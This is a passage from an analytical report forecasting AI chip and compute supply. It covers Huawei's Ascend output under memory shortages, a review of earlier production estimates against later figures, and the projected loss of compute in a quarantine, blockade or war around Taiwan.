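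A stock of 2 to 3 million H100e is the best starting point for a forecast of Chinese AI. Huawei's 880,000 H100e is one part of the 2026 additions to that stock. Using Huawei's output as a stand-in for China's total compute would severely understate that total and overstate how much memory controls can reduce it.

### Whether Chinese factories could grow faster

Some evidence suggests that Chinese chipmaking will expand faster than a model based on CXMT's memory implies. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC aims to raise its 7 nm and 5 nm output to 100,000 wafers a month within about two years, five times its earlier level, and to 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two factories of its own that could exceed SMIC's current output on comparable lines.

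To meet the 2030 goal, SMIC would have to make slightly more than the 463,000 advanced wafers a month that TSMC probably made in the third quarter of 2026, and do so without EUV machines. The starting point is also uncertain, because a fivefold rise to 100,000 wafers a month implies that SMIC began with 20,000, less than half of the SemiAnalysis estimate for the end of 2025.

More logic wafers would help Huawei only if it had enough memory for them. Patel and colleagues, who are among the most optimistic about Chinese factories, estimated in September 2025 that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had enough HBM. That would be about 4 million H100e, or 17% of Nvidia's output. The difference between 4 million and 0.88 million is a fair measure of how much the memory shortage reduces Huawei's output, though it depends on an optimistic view of SMIC's yields.

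The best evidence for faster growth would therefore come from CXMT. Its 2025 accounts show that about 99% of revenue came from ordinary memory, so visible HBM revenue in its next reports would be a clear change. Teardowns of the 950DT could show whether CXMT made the memory and how many dies it stacked. An earlier sign would be a surge in China's purchases of the machines that etch tiny vertical holes through each HBM die for wiring, which would probably precede extra HBM by about a year. Tokyo Electron can still sell some of these machines to China, although its American competitor Lam Research can't.

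Sales of bonding machines are already rising. China's share of revenue at Besi, a Dutch company that makes machines for joining dies directly to each other, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Huawei plans to use this technique to stack processor dies but doesn't expect to sell an Ascend built that way until 2030, and Chinese flash memory makers use similar methods. Besi's sales are therefore weak evidence about AI chips before 2030.

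New logic capacity will take longer to appear in chip sales. SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into a finished Ascend, compared with three months for similar nodes at TSMC, according to a JP Morgan estimate that Tom's Hardware cites. At that pace, a production line that starts in May 2027 will add nothing to Huawei's sales until 2028.

Several favourable surprises together would raise Huawei's 2028 output to three times the central projection, but that would still be only 3% of Nvidia's. Huawei's output would reach about 3 million H100e if CXMT gave HBM 30% of its capacity instead of 20%, CXMT's yield was 50% higher than Epoch AI assumes, and Huawei also sold 750,000 chips without HBM.

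## Checking earlier estimates against later evidence

Several forecasts of AI chip output are now old enough to check. The best check is against a count that a company later publishes, as Amazon and Nvidia have done. Huawei publishes no counts, so analysts can only compare an old estimate of its output with a newer one based on better information.

### The American estimate of 200,000 chips

Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei's Ascend "production capacity for 2025 will be at or below 200,000", according to *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. He expected most or all of the chips to go to companies in China, and warned against a false sense of security. The official record, the House of Representatives' *Bureau of Industry and Security Fiscal Year 2026 Budget* (2025), dates the hearing to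 12 June 2025.

Kessler's figure was an upper limit on capacity. Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported the same day that Huawei would be able to make "just 200,000" chips, which sounds more like a forecast of output.

Later estimates are much higher than Kessler's limit. Patel and colleagues put 2025 output at 805,000 Ascend chips, and the brokerage Bernstein put it at 700,000. Bloomberg reported about 300,000 of the 910C model alone. Epoch AI weighed these figures and settled on 800,000, which is four times Kessler's limit. Even Bloomberg's partial count is 1.5 times the limit.

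The Commerce Department's inputs aren't public, so the reason for the gap has to be inferred. Epoch AI suggests that the 200,000 may cover only chips made entirely in China. That would make the statement true, but the number would still be oddly high. At the end of 2025, the Chinese memory maker CXMT was putting about 5,000 wafers a month into high-bandwidth memory (HBM). With the yields used earlier for CXMT and 500 dies per wafer, that is enough for fewer than 8,000 910Cs a month, and CXMT had only just reached that rate. If the department instead counted every chip with a Chinese processor die, 200,000 looks far too low, because Patel and colleagues expected the foundry SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs.

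The department's limit left out most of the chips Huawei could assemble from foreign parts, no matter what the department was counting. Huawei had 2.9 million processor dies from TSMC and millions of stacks of Korean memory. The analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei 910C in 2025 and found components from TSMC, Samsung and SK hynix, according to a letter from the House Select Committee on China (2025).

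The same letter cites a second official estimate that erred the other way. When White House officials decided in December 2025 to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, they reportedly considered a forecast that Huawei's capacity for 910Cs would reach "a few million" in 2026. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 430,000 910Cs in 2026, and 1.5 million Ascends of all types. SMIC could plausibly make processor dies for a few million chips, but Huawei didn't have the memory to finish them.

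### The forecast that Huawei's output would fall

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. A 910C uses eight stacks, so they expected this supply to support 250,000 to 300,000 chips. They also expected Huawei's foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. Without smuggling, total Ascend output would therefore fall from 805,000 to about 300,000.

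A year later, Epoch AI published a model, which *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarises. The model projects that Huawei will make 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM in 2026, close to the earlier forecast, but its projected total of 1.5 million chips is five times that forecast.

The close match in chip numbers is partly a coincidence, because the two numbers refer to different chips, and it hides errors in the forecasts of both memory output and computing power. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei will put the Chinese memory into the 950DT, which uses four stacks instead of eight. At an 80% packaging yield, 240,000 of these chips need 1.2 million stacks, 40% fewer than Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make, partly because Epoch AI assumes that a quarter of CXMT's output goes to other Chinese chip designers. The 950DTs also provide only about 120,000 H100 equivalents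 (H100e), compared with 190,000 to 230,000 for the 910Cs in the forecast.

The total was wrong mainly because Huawei substituted another type of memory for HBM. About 60% of the 1.26 million Ascends without Chinese HBM are 950PRs, which probably use something close to LPDDR. Patel and colleagues had dismissed LPDDR as unsuitable for leading language models. They may have been right about a chip that has to handle every workload, but Huawei designed the 950PR only for prefill.

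The stockpile of foreign memory accounts for another 22% of those chips. Both firms start from the same 13 million stacks of foreign HBM, but Epoch AI thinks enough was left at the end of 2025 for 280,000 more 910Cs. To get that figure, Epoch AI subtracts the memory used in Ascends made from late 2024 onwards. If the 13 million stacks also supplied the Ascends that Huawei made earlier in 2024, enough was left for only about 90,000 910Cs.

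Smuggled memory accounts for the remaining 18%, or 230,000 chips. Huawei would still make 1.27 million Ascends without those chips, but Patel and colleagues had said it couldn't make even a million.

The later numbers could be wrong too. Half of the 1.5 million comes from a shipping plan that Tom's Hardware reported, and Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the last quarter of 2026. The 240,000 is therefore still largely a forecast, and the score is provisional until 2027.

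SemiAnalysis has also raised its forecast for CXMT's total capacity. Patel and colleagues expected 490,000 wafers a month in 2030, but the newer forecast is 500,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's factories are growing faster than the 2025 article predicted, even though its HBM output is lower in Epoch AI's model.

### Forecasts for Amazon, Nvidia, TSMC and Intel

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Amazon had received 2.5 million of its Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025. A month later, Amazon said it had "landed" 1.4 million.

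Epoch AI had used satellite images and Amazon's own statements to estimate that two large data centres in Indiana and Mississippi held about a million Trainium2s. To estimate the total, it also needed two shares that nobody publishes. It now puts the two sites' share of the AI company Anthropic's Trainium2s at 70 to 85%, and Anthropic's share of all Trainium2s at 60 to 90%. Those ranges imply a total of 1.35 to 2.5 million chips. Amazon's disclosure implies that the two sites held about three-quarters of the total, so the count at the sites was probably sound and the error came from the extrapolation.

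Morgan Stanley's forecast was much more accurate and came much earlier. In February 2025, the bank used TSMC's packaging allocations to predict that TSMC would produce 1.1 million Trainium2s that year. Epoch AI also gets 1.1 million for 2025 when it divides Amazon's total between years, although that division relies on an estimate by SemiAnalysis.

Epoch AI's revenue model undercounted Nvidia's Blackwell chips by 15% and overcounted the older Hopper chips, estimating 4.3 million compared with the 4 million Nvidia disclosed. These errors nearly cancel, so the estimated total of 6.84 million chips is only 2% below Nvidia's 7 million. Epoch AI may therefore have assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. Because each Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100e, the estimate of total compute is about 7% too low.

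TSMC's packaging capacity has also grown faster than the forecasts that Epoch AI collected, according to the newer reports from Taiwan.

| Forecast | Forecast figure | Later figure | Later ÷ forecast | Source of later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's 2025 output (Commerce Department) | up to 200,000 | 800,000 | 4.0 or more | Analysts |
| Ascends with Chinese HBM, 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | 250,000–300,000 | 240,000 | 0.8–1.0 | Analysts |
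| All Ascends, 2026 (Patel and colleagues) | 300,000 | 1.5 million | 5.0 | Analysts |
| Trainium2s by end of 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 0.6 | Amazon |
| Trainium2s made in 2025 (Morgan Stanley) | 1.1 million | 1.1 million | 1.0 | Amazon and analysts |
| Blackwells by October 2025 (Epoch AI) | 2.54 million | 3 million | 1.2 | Nvidia |
| CoWoS wafers a month, end of 2026 (several analysts) | 90,000–110,000 | 130,000 | 1.2–1.4 | Trade press |

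These few cases were chosen because later figures exist for them, so they can't give a general error rate. But the two largest errors were both in forecasts of Huawei's total output, and both forecasts left out parts or designs that let Huawei avoid the expected shortage.

Companies' own targets also deserve scepticism. In late 2024 Intel aimed to sell 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 AI chips in 2025, after missing a much smaller target for 2024. It apparently stopped reporting Gaudi revenue separately and wrote off $361 million of related inventory in 2025. The same caution applies to the Chinese designer Cambricon, which sold about 110,000 of its main AI chips in 2025 and reportedly aims for 500,000 in 2026.

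### Several reports from one source

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis roughly agree on Huawei's output, but their estimates are not independent. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's figures for CXMT's wafers and for the stock of foreign HBM, and prefers SemiAnalysis's count of 910Cs for 2025. If SemiAnalysis has overestimated CXMT's HBM wafers by half, both organizations' estimates of Chinese memory are too high.

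Suppose *n* estimates have errors of the same typical size, and every pair of errors has a correlation ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Four estimates with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2 independent ones. A forecaster who treated them as four would make the uncertainty range about half as wide as it should be.

A reader can check whether estimates share a source by tracing each number back to the person who first measured or calculated it, then counting those people instead of the reports. Epoch AI makes this fairly easy because it publishes its inputs. The Wall Street Journal's report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026 may not be separate confirmation of Epoch AI's total, because half of that total is also a reported Huawei plan, and both numbers may come partly from the company.

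Epoch AI warns that errors in its chip sales data also carry over into its component estimates. It estimates that Amazon used 6% of the world's HBM by value in 2025. If it had kept its first Trainium2 estimate, that share would have been nearly 11%, and the combined share of the four largest American designers would have been about 95% instead of 90%. A mistake about one company's data centres would have made memory look scarcer.

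### Checks on a new estimate

Old shares are a common source of error. The 92% for Taiwan is an extreme case because it describes 2019, but a share can go out of date within a year. Nvidia used 46% of the world's HBM by value in 2024. Applying that share to the $35 billion market of 2025 gives $16 billion of memory for Nvidia, whereas Epoch AI estimates that it used $24.3 billion. Readers can check which year a share describes and how much it changed the following year. If there is no newer figure, they can repeat the calculation with a shift as large as Nvidia's to see whether the conclusion depends on the share staying fixed.

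Another easy mistake is to read capacity as output, as happened with both official estimates for Huawei. To check a capacity figure, the reader can work out how many finished chips each of the other inputs would allow and use the smallest number. SMIC's capacity might have supported 5 million 910Cs in 2026, but 2 million stacks of memory would have supported no more than 250,000. Production can also exceed sales. Cambricon made 127,673 chips of all kinds in 2025 but sold 117,436, or 8% fewer, even though its chips were in demand.

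Export controls often take effect weeks or months after governments announce them, and buyers stock up in the meantime. At an 80% packaging yield, the 7 million HBM stacks that Samsung rushed to China in December 2024 were enough for 700,000 910Cs, nearly a year of Huawei's output. A forecaster should record the announcement and effective dates, estimate how much suppliers could ship between them, and push back the predicted shortage by however long that supply would last. The November 2026 rule on rented compute doesn't take effect until February 2027. Chinese companies can't stockpile rented compute, but they can move training runs to before that date.

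A forecaster who divides the supply of a scarce input by the amount used in today's product assumes the design won't change. Two million HBM stacks support 250,000 chips at eight stacks each, or 500,000 at four, before packaging losses. If the designer can switch to another kind of memory, HBM supply doesn't limit production. The reader can calculate all three cases and then check the company's published roadmap. Huawei's 950PR has the same memory capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth, which suggested that Huawei was no longer using ordinary HBM.

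### Evidence from outside the forecast

Teardowns are the most direct test of where parts came from. When TechInsights opened a 910C, it found that Huawei was still relying on foreign processors and memory, which counting Chinese factories could not have revealed. The teardown couldn't show how many chips Huawei had made.

Market totals provide a rougher check on the stockpile. Epoch AI couldn't assign $2.65 billion of the HBM sold in late 2024 to the four American designers, about $1 billion more than in the previous quarter. The unexplained amount fell to $940 million in early 2025, after the controls took effect. Samsung's 7 million stacks would have been worth $1.3 to $1.7 billion, so the totals support a rush of roughly that size or perhaps slightly smaller. The totals are useful because Epoch AI derived them mostly from the memory makers' accounts and Counterpoint Research's market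 shares, not from SemiAnalysis.

Customs data could test the same claim, because more than a billion dollars of extra memory should be visible in South Korea's exports to China for December 2024. But customs categories are too broad to separate HBM from other memory, and goods that pass through a third country appear under the wrong destination. Some distributors also sent HBM to China attached to non-functional chips, which customs officers may have recorded as processors. A surge in recorded memory exports would still be good evidence of stockpiling, but stockpiling could have happened without a visible surge.

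Satellite images show where chips end up. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia by measuring the cooling equipment on its roofs, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat that the cooling has to remove. Four buildings had enough cooling for 286 megawatts of computing equipment. They excluded other buildings that looked almost identical but had far fewer cooling towers, so an estimate based on the number of buildings would have overstated the site's compute.

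The images also show whether a building is in use. One appears to show water vapour above a cooling tower. In others, the fans have coloured "ghosts", which appear when a fan moves during the exposure. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses such signs to date the opening of each building, and finds the first running in June 2025 and the third by August 2026. It assumes about 76% of the racks are occupied, the reported rate for the whole district, and estimates that the three buildings draw 170 megawatts.

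Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger buildings hold about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, or 81,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Their power estimate doesn't depend on chip sales, but their chip counts do, because they chose the mix of chips from Epoch AI's own sales data, allowing four months between sale and use. Their finding that Horinger holds about 11% of all 910Cs therefore can't confirm those sales data.

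The site provides some evidence against the estimate of 200,000. Huawei made about 50,000 910Cs in 2024, so if it made at most 200,000 Ascends in 2025, Horinger's 105,000 would equal at least 42% of all the 910Cs from those two years. Cottier and Bye think two other Chinese sites probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. If those sites also use 910Cs, the three would together need more than 300,000. This evidence is only moderately strong, because some of the chips could date from early 2026 and the range for Horinger is wide, and it can't distinguish between estimates of 700,000 and 800,000.

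Data-centre observation will be more useful as analysts cover more sites and check dated predictions. Epoch AI expects the fourth Horinger building to be running by 22 December 2026 and another building, with about 76,000 950DTs, to be running around February 2028. New images can show whether the buildings open on time and how much cooling they have, but someone would still have to open a chip to find out who made its memory.

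## Projecting compute after a war or blockade around Taiwan

China claims Taiwan and has never ruled out taking the island by force. A conflict there could reduce the supply of AI chips far more than export controls have. The world has never lost access to Taiwan's chip factories, so forecasters have no earlier case to check a projection against and can only choose assumptions and calculate the results.

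### A quarantine, a blockade and a war

In a quarantine, China would claim the right to inspect cargo going to and from Taiwan and would stop some ships and planes, which would delay chip exports but not end them. In a full blockade, Chinese forces would stop nearly all traffic. A war could also damage the chip factories or cut off their power, and it could disrupt exports from South Korea, where SK hynix and Samsung make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

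To project compute after either a war or a blockade, a forecaster has to estimate how much of the chip supply comes from Taiwan and how long the disruption would last. The projection also depends on the chips already in production or storage, the capacity that survives elsewhere, and the time Taiwan's factories would need to recover.

| | Quarantine | Blockade | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply lost | None, but deliveries are late | Taiwan's share | Taiwan's share, perhaps South Korea's too |
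| Duration | Weeks or months | Probably months | Probably months of fighting |
| Chips in production in Taiwan | Arrive late | Wait on the island | May not survive |
| Capacity elsewhere | Unaffected | Mostly unaffected | Depends on how far the war spreads |
| Recovery | Weeks | Months | Years if the factories are gone |

Bloomberg Economics, whose February 2026 scenarios appeared in Insurance Journal, assumes for simplicity that a blockade or a war lasts a year. It expects a real blockade to end much sooner and considers a few months of fighting plausible.

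A quarantine has the smallest effect. If inspections delay every chip by four weeks, the stock of compute at any date is what it would otherwise have been four weeks earlier. For a stock that grows 3.3-fold a year, this puts it about 9% below the baseline, and the gap mostly closes once the inspections end.

A long blockade would stop production as well as exports. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Fortune (2023) that every chip factory in Taiwan needs regular imports of spare parts, gases and chemicals. After the blockade, the factories could ship the delayed chips they had made from stored materials, but the chips they never started would be lost.

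Packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks, so roughly 15% of a year's output is at those stages at any time. In a blockade, most of those chips would be stuck in Taiwan.

Chips that had already left Taiwan would still add to the number in use for a while. Cottier and Bye allowed four months between sale and use at Huawei's Horinger site. If delays were similar elsewhere, counts of installed chips would not show the effect of a blockade at first. Bloomberg Economics expects chip inventories to run out within weeks.

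### Taiwan's share of advanced logic

Projecting compute after a blockade requires Taiwan's share of advanced logic rather than TSMC's, but published estimates of that share differ. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips at about 90%. Bloomberg Economics uses 62%, based on 2024 capacity. Its figure draws on work by Varadarajan and colleagues, so it probably includes 7 nm lines and other capacity below 10 nm.

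A rough calculation for advanced logic (5 nm-class nodes or newer) starts from the third quarter of 2026, when TSMC made about 463,000 of the world's roughly 514,000 wafers a month. TSMC doesn't publish its Arizona factory's output, but Apple says the factory is making more than 100 million chips for it in 2026, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). If each wafer yields 550 good chips, which is reasonable for chips of about 100 mm², Apple uses around 15,000 of the factory's wafers a month.

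Nvidia and AMD also use the factory, so 25,000 wafers a month is a fair guess for its total output. Subtracting that leaves 438,000 wafers a month in Taiwan, or 85% of the world total. If the guess were off by 10,000 wafers a month in either direction, Taiwan's share would change by only two percentage points.

### What the loss does to the stock

Suppose the stock of compute starts at 1 and would normally grow to 3.3 in a year, an increase of 2.3. If a crisis removes 90% of that increase, the world adds only 0.23 and ends the year with 1.23, or 37% of the 3.3 it would otherwise have had.

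More generally, if a crisis removes a fraction *L* of supply for a fraction *t* of the year, and the stock would normally have grown by a factor *g*, then

stock as a share of baseline = 1 − *L* × *t* × (*g* − 1) ÷ *g*.

This assumes that additions arrive evenly through the year. The table also gives results for 2.6-fold growth, the rate that Epoch AI reported in November 2026:

| Loss of supply | Stock after a year (3.3-fold growth) | Share of baseline | Share of baseline (2.6-fold growth) |
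|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 100% | 100% |
| 50% for three months | 3.01 | 91% | 92% |
| 90% for three months | 2.78 | 84% | 86% |
| 50% for a year | 2.15 | 65% | 69% |
| 90% for a year | 1.23 | 37% | 45% |

Multiplying a compute forecast by 0.1 would give a stock only 0.33 times the one already running, which is impossible unless two-thirds of those chips also disappear. This shortcut wrongly applies a cut in one year's supply to all the chips the industry has sold so far.

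The losses also translate into delays. With 3.3-fold growth, the baseline stock passes 1.23 after about two months, so losing 90% of supply for a year leaves the world ten months behind. Losing 90% for three months leaves it less than two months behind.

The timing of the stoppage also matters, because the industry ships more chips at the end of a year than at the beginning. If production grows smoothly, losing 90% of output for three months leaves the stock at 91% of the baseline when the loss occurs in the first quarter, and at 77% when it occurs in the last.

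Factories can lose as much output during recovery as during the stoppage. If a blockade halts production for three months and the factories then take six months to return steadily to full output, they lose half their output during those six months, which raises the total loss from three months' output to six. If these factories make 90% of the chips, the compute stock would end the year at 69% of the baseline instead of 84%.

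The gap would widen in a second year even if nothing else went wrong. If surviving factories kept adding 0.23 a year, the stock would reach 1.46 while the baseline reached 10.9, leaving the world with 13% of the compute expected. Retirements would also matter more by then. About 70% of the starting stock would be less than a year old when the war began, so with a three-year life those chips would be due for retirement in the third year after that. Owners who couldn't buy replacements would probably keep old chips running longer.

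### Whether AI would really lose 90%

In 2025, AI used about a tenth of the world's advanced logic chip production. If Taiwan's 85% share were lost, the remaining 15% would be more than enough for AI, provided that phone and PC makers gave up all their wafers.

That margin has since shrunk. In the third quarter of 2026, AI chips probably needed around 85,000 advanced wafers a month, and factories outside Taiwan made about 76,000. Those factories could meet 90% of AI's needs if AI chip designers got every wafer, 45% if they got half, and 15% if every customer's supply fell by the same percentage. Forecasts based on AI's 2025 share of the industry's output would overestimate how much of AI's needs these factories could meet, and the margin will probably keep shrinking as that share grows.

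Other customers would not easily give up production capacity. Bloomberg's analysts estimate that a war could cost Apple more than 90% of its iPhone sales and cut world smartphone sales by as much as 80%. Apple already has chips in production in Arizona and would have strong reasons to keep that capacity. Intel's factories are also busy, since Intel makes more than 70% of PC processors.

Arizona would be the most useful surviving source because it already makes Blackwell dies, so Nvidia would not have to redesign anything. With the yields used earlier, one wafer supplies enough dies for 18.7 finished B300s. At 25,000 wafers a month, the factory could supply the dies for 5.6 million B300s a year, close to the 5.9 million chips of all types that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. To reach that output, Nvidia would need every wafer the factory makes. Its next generation of GPUs also uses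 a 3 nm process that Arizona can't run yet.

Moving a design to Samsung or Intel means getting it to work on a new process, which takes years, according to Ben Thompson's *TSMC Risk* in Stratechery. Engineers have to fit the design to the new foundry's rules, make new masks, test the first chips and find out why some fail.

Early yields would probably be poor as well. If 35% of large dies worked instead of 65%, a wafer would supply enough dies for ten B300s instead of nearly 19. Even after the design was ready, a forecaster who counted Samsung wafers as equal to TSMC wafers would overstate the number of AI chips they could supply by almost a factor of two.

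Packaging is a more serious obstacle than any of these. All of TSMC's CoWoS lines are in Taiwan, and TSMC has about 90% of the world's advanced packaging capacity. Some of the other 10% is also on the island, because several of the other packaging firms are Taiwanese. At the end of 2025, the four large American designers were using 84% of CoWoS capacity. Even if all of that 10% survived and went to them, they could make only about 12% of their normal number of chips.

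A 90% loss is therefore a reasonable assumption for the first year of a blockade or war, but packaging justifies it better than TSMC's share of logic chip production does. Dies made in Arizona would pile up because nobody could package them.

Packaging should recover sooner than logic because it doesn't need EUV machines. Packaging equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and TSMC added roughly 25,000 wafers a month of CoWoS capacity during 2024. Intel could also offer EMIB, its competing process. Designers might avoid CoWoS by using ordinary memory, as Huawei probably did with the 950PR, but the resulting chip would suit only some kinds of work.

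A war that also cut off South Korea would leave fewer ways to replace the lost production. The South Korean firms SK hynix and Samsung supply nearly 80% of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Micron, which supplies most of the rest, makes some of its HBM in Taiwan. If half of Micron's HBM comes from Japan (an illustrative share), the world would keep about 11% of its supply. AI already uses nearly all HBM, so diverting it from other buyers would hardly help, and new packaging plants would have little memory to package.

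### New capacity outside Taiwan

TSMC is expanding quickly in Arizona, but only one of its factories there makes chips so far. TSMC broke ground on a fifth factory on 4 December 2026. The company plans to spend $265 billion on the site, which will eventually have more than six logic factories and at least two packaging plants.

| Project | Status in late 2026 | Expected next step |
|---|---|---|
| First Arizona factory | Making 4 nm chips since late 2024 | |
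| Second Arizona factory | Installing equipment | 3 nm production in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third Arizona factory | Under construction | Equipment in September 2027, 2 nm production by 2030 |
| Fifth Arizona factory | Groundbreaking | No date |
| TSMC packaging in Arizona | Early construction | CoWoS before 2029 |
| Amkor packaging in Arizona | Under construction | Production in early 2028 |

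*台积电法说会* (张), an account of TSMC's October earnings call, gives the date for the second factory, which is earlier than the company originally planned. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) gives the equipment date for the third. Qualifying a production line can take up to a year after the tools arrive (TrendForce, *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab*, 2025), and may take longer for newer processes, so a forecaster shouldn't count a finished building as capacity.

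Other customers are planning to use the new lines. AMD (2026) has validated server processors in Arizona and intends to make its next generation there at 2 nm. These general-purpose processors would compete with AI accelerators for wafers in a crisis.

Arizona will have no plant that can do advanced packaging at scale until Amkor's opens in 2028. Evertiq's *TSMC partners with Amkor to accelerate advanced packaging in US* (2026) reports that TSMC has agreed a framework for buying packaging and testing from Amkor. A forecast for 2027 should assume that the new 3 nm factory will be of limited use until someone builds packaging capacity outside Taiwan, while a forecast for 2029 can count more of the factory's output.

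TSMC's projects in other countries would help less. Tom's Hardware reports that construction has stalled on the company's second Japanese factory, which could eventually make 3 nm chips, and that its German factory will make nothing newer than 12 nm.

Intel's main addition is Fab 52 in Arizona. Borecraft's *TSMC is ramping 2nm at five fab phases in year one* (2026) puts the fab's limit at about 40,000 wafers a month, which is nearly half of what AI chips needed in late 2026. Intel could also package accelerators, but the large chip designers have not designed their main chips for its processes.

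Samsung is harder to assess. Its revenue suggests it had capacity for 16,000 to 50,000 advanced wafers a month in mid-2026. Counterpoint Research's *TSMC strengthening foundry leadership amid strong AI and packaging demand* says the outlook for Samsung's advanced nodes depends largely on its 2 nm process and on whether its work for Tesla attracts other customers. Samsung's Korean factories would survive a blockade of Taiwan, but in a wider war they might be as hard to reach as TSMC's.

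Taiwan's share will probably fall only slowly. 张 reports that TSMC plans 13 new logic and packaging factories in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, doubts that American capacity will ever match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity* (2026).

TSMC has said it will make 30% of its most advanced chips in Arizona once six factories are running there (Axios, *TSMC speeds up chip factory expansion in Phoenix*, 2025). If TSMC still had 90% of the world market and made the other 70% in Taiwan, the island's share would be 63%. Losing that production for a year would leave the compute stock at 56% of the baseline instead of 37%, if packaging and memory production had also moved.

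### How long it would take to replace TSMC

Estimates of the recovery time range from less than two years to more than a decade. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum, cites one report in which other companies catch up with TSMC in 20 months. It also cites a prediction that world microprocessor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years.

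Losing Taiwan's factories could not cause the second effect by itself, because the island has only about 20% of world semiconductor production, according to Vision of Humanity. Production could fall much further if factories in other countries stopped for lack of Taiwanese materials, but someone would probably replace those materials within 15 years. The 20-month estimate has a different weakness, which is that a competitor could match TSMC's technology and still have far less capacity.

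Forecasters have also argued about whether losing TSMC would delay transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect comparable to the industrial revolution. Those who expect a delay of several years point out that the steps needed to replace TSMC's production would happen one after another. Nvidia would first have to secure capacity at Samsung, which would have to get out of commitments to existing customers. Engineers would then have to adapt the chip designs and raise yields, and companies would have to build new factories to fill TSMC's other lost orders.

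Critics reply that Samsung is only about one generation behind TSMC and Intel perhaps two, and that Samsung made an earlier generation of Nvidia's gaming GPUs. A chip one generation older would be slower, but a developer could still train models on it.

Some of this disagreement depends on how much of TSMC's output would need replacing. Each existing EUV machine supports roughly 1,800 advanced wafers a month, so replacing Taiwan's 438,000 would take about 243 machines. If ASML follows its plans and two-thirds of its EUV machines go to logic, it would deliver 57 for logic in 2027 and 69 in 2028. At 69 a year after that, it would finish replacing Taiwan's machines in the second half of 2030. Chipmakers would also need factories for these machines, and TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says a factory takes two to three years to build.

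AI needs far fewer machines than the whole industry. Its 85,000 wafers a month require about 47, or ten months of 2027 deliveries, and some suitable machines are already running in Arizona, South Korea and Intel's factories. A delay of several years is likely for the industry as a whole, but a two-year delay is plausible for AI alone if AI chip designers can outbid all other buyers and secure enough packaging and memory.

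That conclusion depends on when the war happens. If AI chip designers are already using most of Samsung's and Intel's capacity by then, they won't be able to move more production there after losing TSMC.

The effect of a delay on a forecast also depends on when the forecaster expects transformative AI. If the forecaster's most likely date is 2030, a three-year delay would hardly change the estimated chance that it arrives by 2043, but it could change that chance a great deal if the most likely date is 2041.

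### Economic estimates and what they leave out

The best-known estimates of the damage from a Taiwan crisis measure lost economic output. Bloomberg Economics published estimates in January 2024 and February 2026, and The Columbian reprinted the method behind the first. Vision of Humanity reports separate estimates from the Institute for Economics and Peace.

| Estimate | Event | Fall in output of advanced electronics | Loss of world GDP in the first year |
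|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Economics, 2024 | War | 85% | 10.2% |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | War | 75% outside China | 9.6%, or $10.6 trillion |
| Bloomberg Economics, 2026 | Blockade | 60% | 5.3% |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | War | Not given | $10 trillion |
| Institute for Economics and Peace | Blockade | Not given | 2.8%, or $2.7 trillion |

Bloomberg starts from Taiwan's share of chip capacity and assumes that industries using those chips cut production by the same proportion. In the 2024 war scenario, the world also loses most of its access to South Korean production. The 2026 version includes Chinese export bans and damage to shipping across East Asia. Both versions then add the effects of trade barriers and falling financial markets.

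Bloomberg and the institute give similar estimates of the economic loss from a war, but their estimates for a blockade differ. Bloomberg's estimate of the global loss from a blockade is almost twice the institute's, yet it expects Taiwan's economy to shrink by 12.5%, while the institute expects nearly 40%. The war estimates may not be independent, since the institute's figure of $10 trillion matches Bloomberg's 2024 total and the institute's article doesn't explain how it was calculated.

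These estimates don't model compute. They don't include a stock of AI chips, and they treat all buyers of advanced chips alike. An AI forecaster can use Bloomberg's 60% as one possible loss of supply, which would leave the stock of AI chips at 58% of the baseline after a year. But the 60% refers to logic capacity, and the loss of Taiwan's packaging would hurt AI more than the loss of its logic capacity.

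Bloomberg is mostly uncertain about substitution. Its 2024 version says that other countries might expand production, or manufacturers might find ways around missing parts. If instead no product that needs an advanced or older logic chip could be made, the estimated loss in a war would rise to 14% of world GDP.

A financial crash could reduce spending on AI just as chips became scarce. If companies could afford only half of their planned chip purchases but factories could supply only 10% of them, supply would still be the limit. In a milder crisis that removed a quarter of the supply, the drop in spending could reduce purchases more than the shortage did, and adding the two losses would count some missing chips twice.

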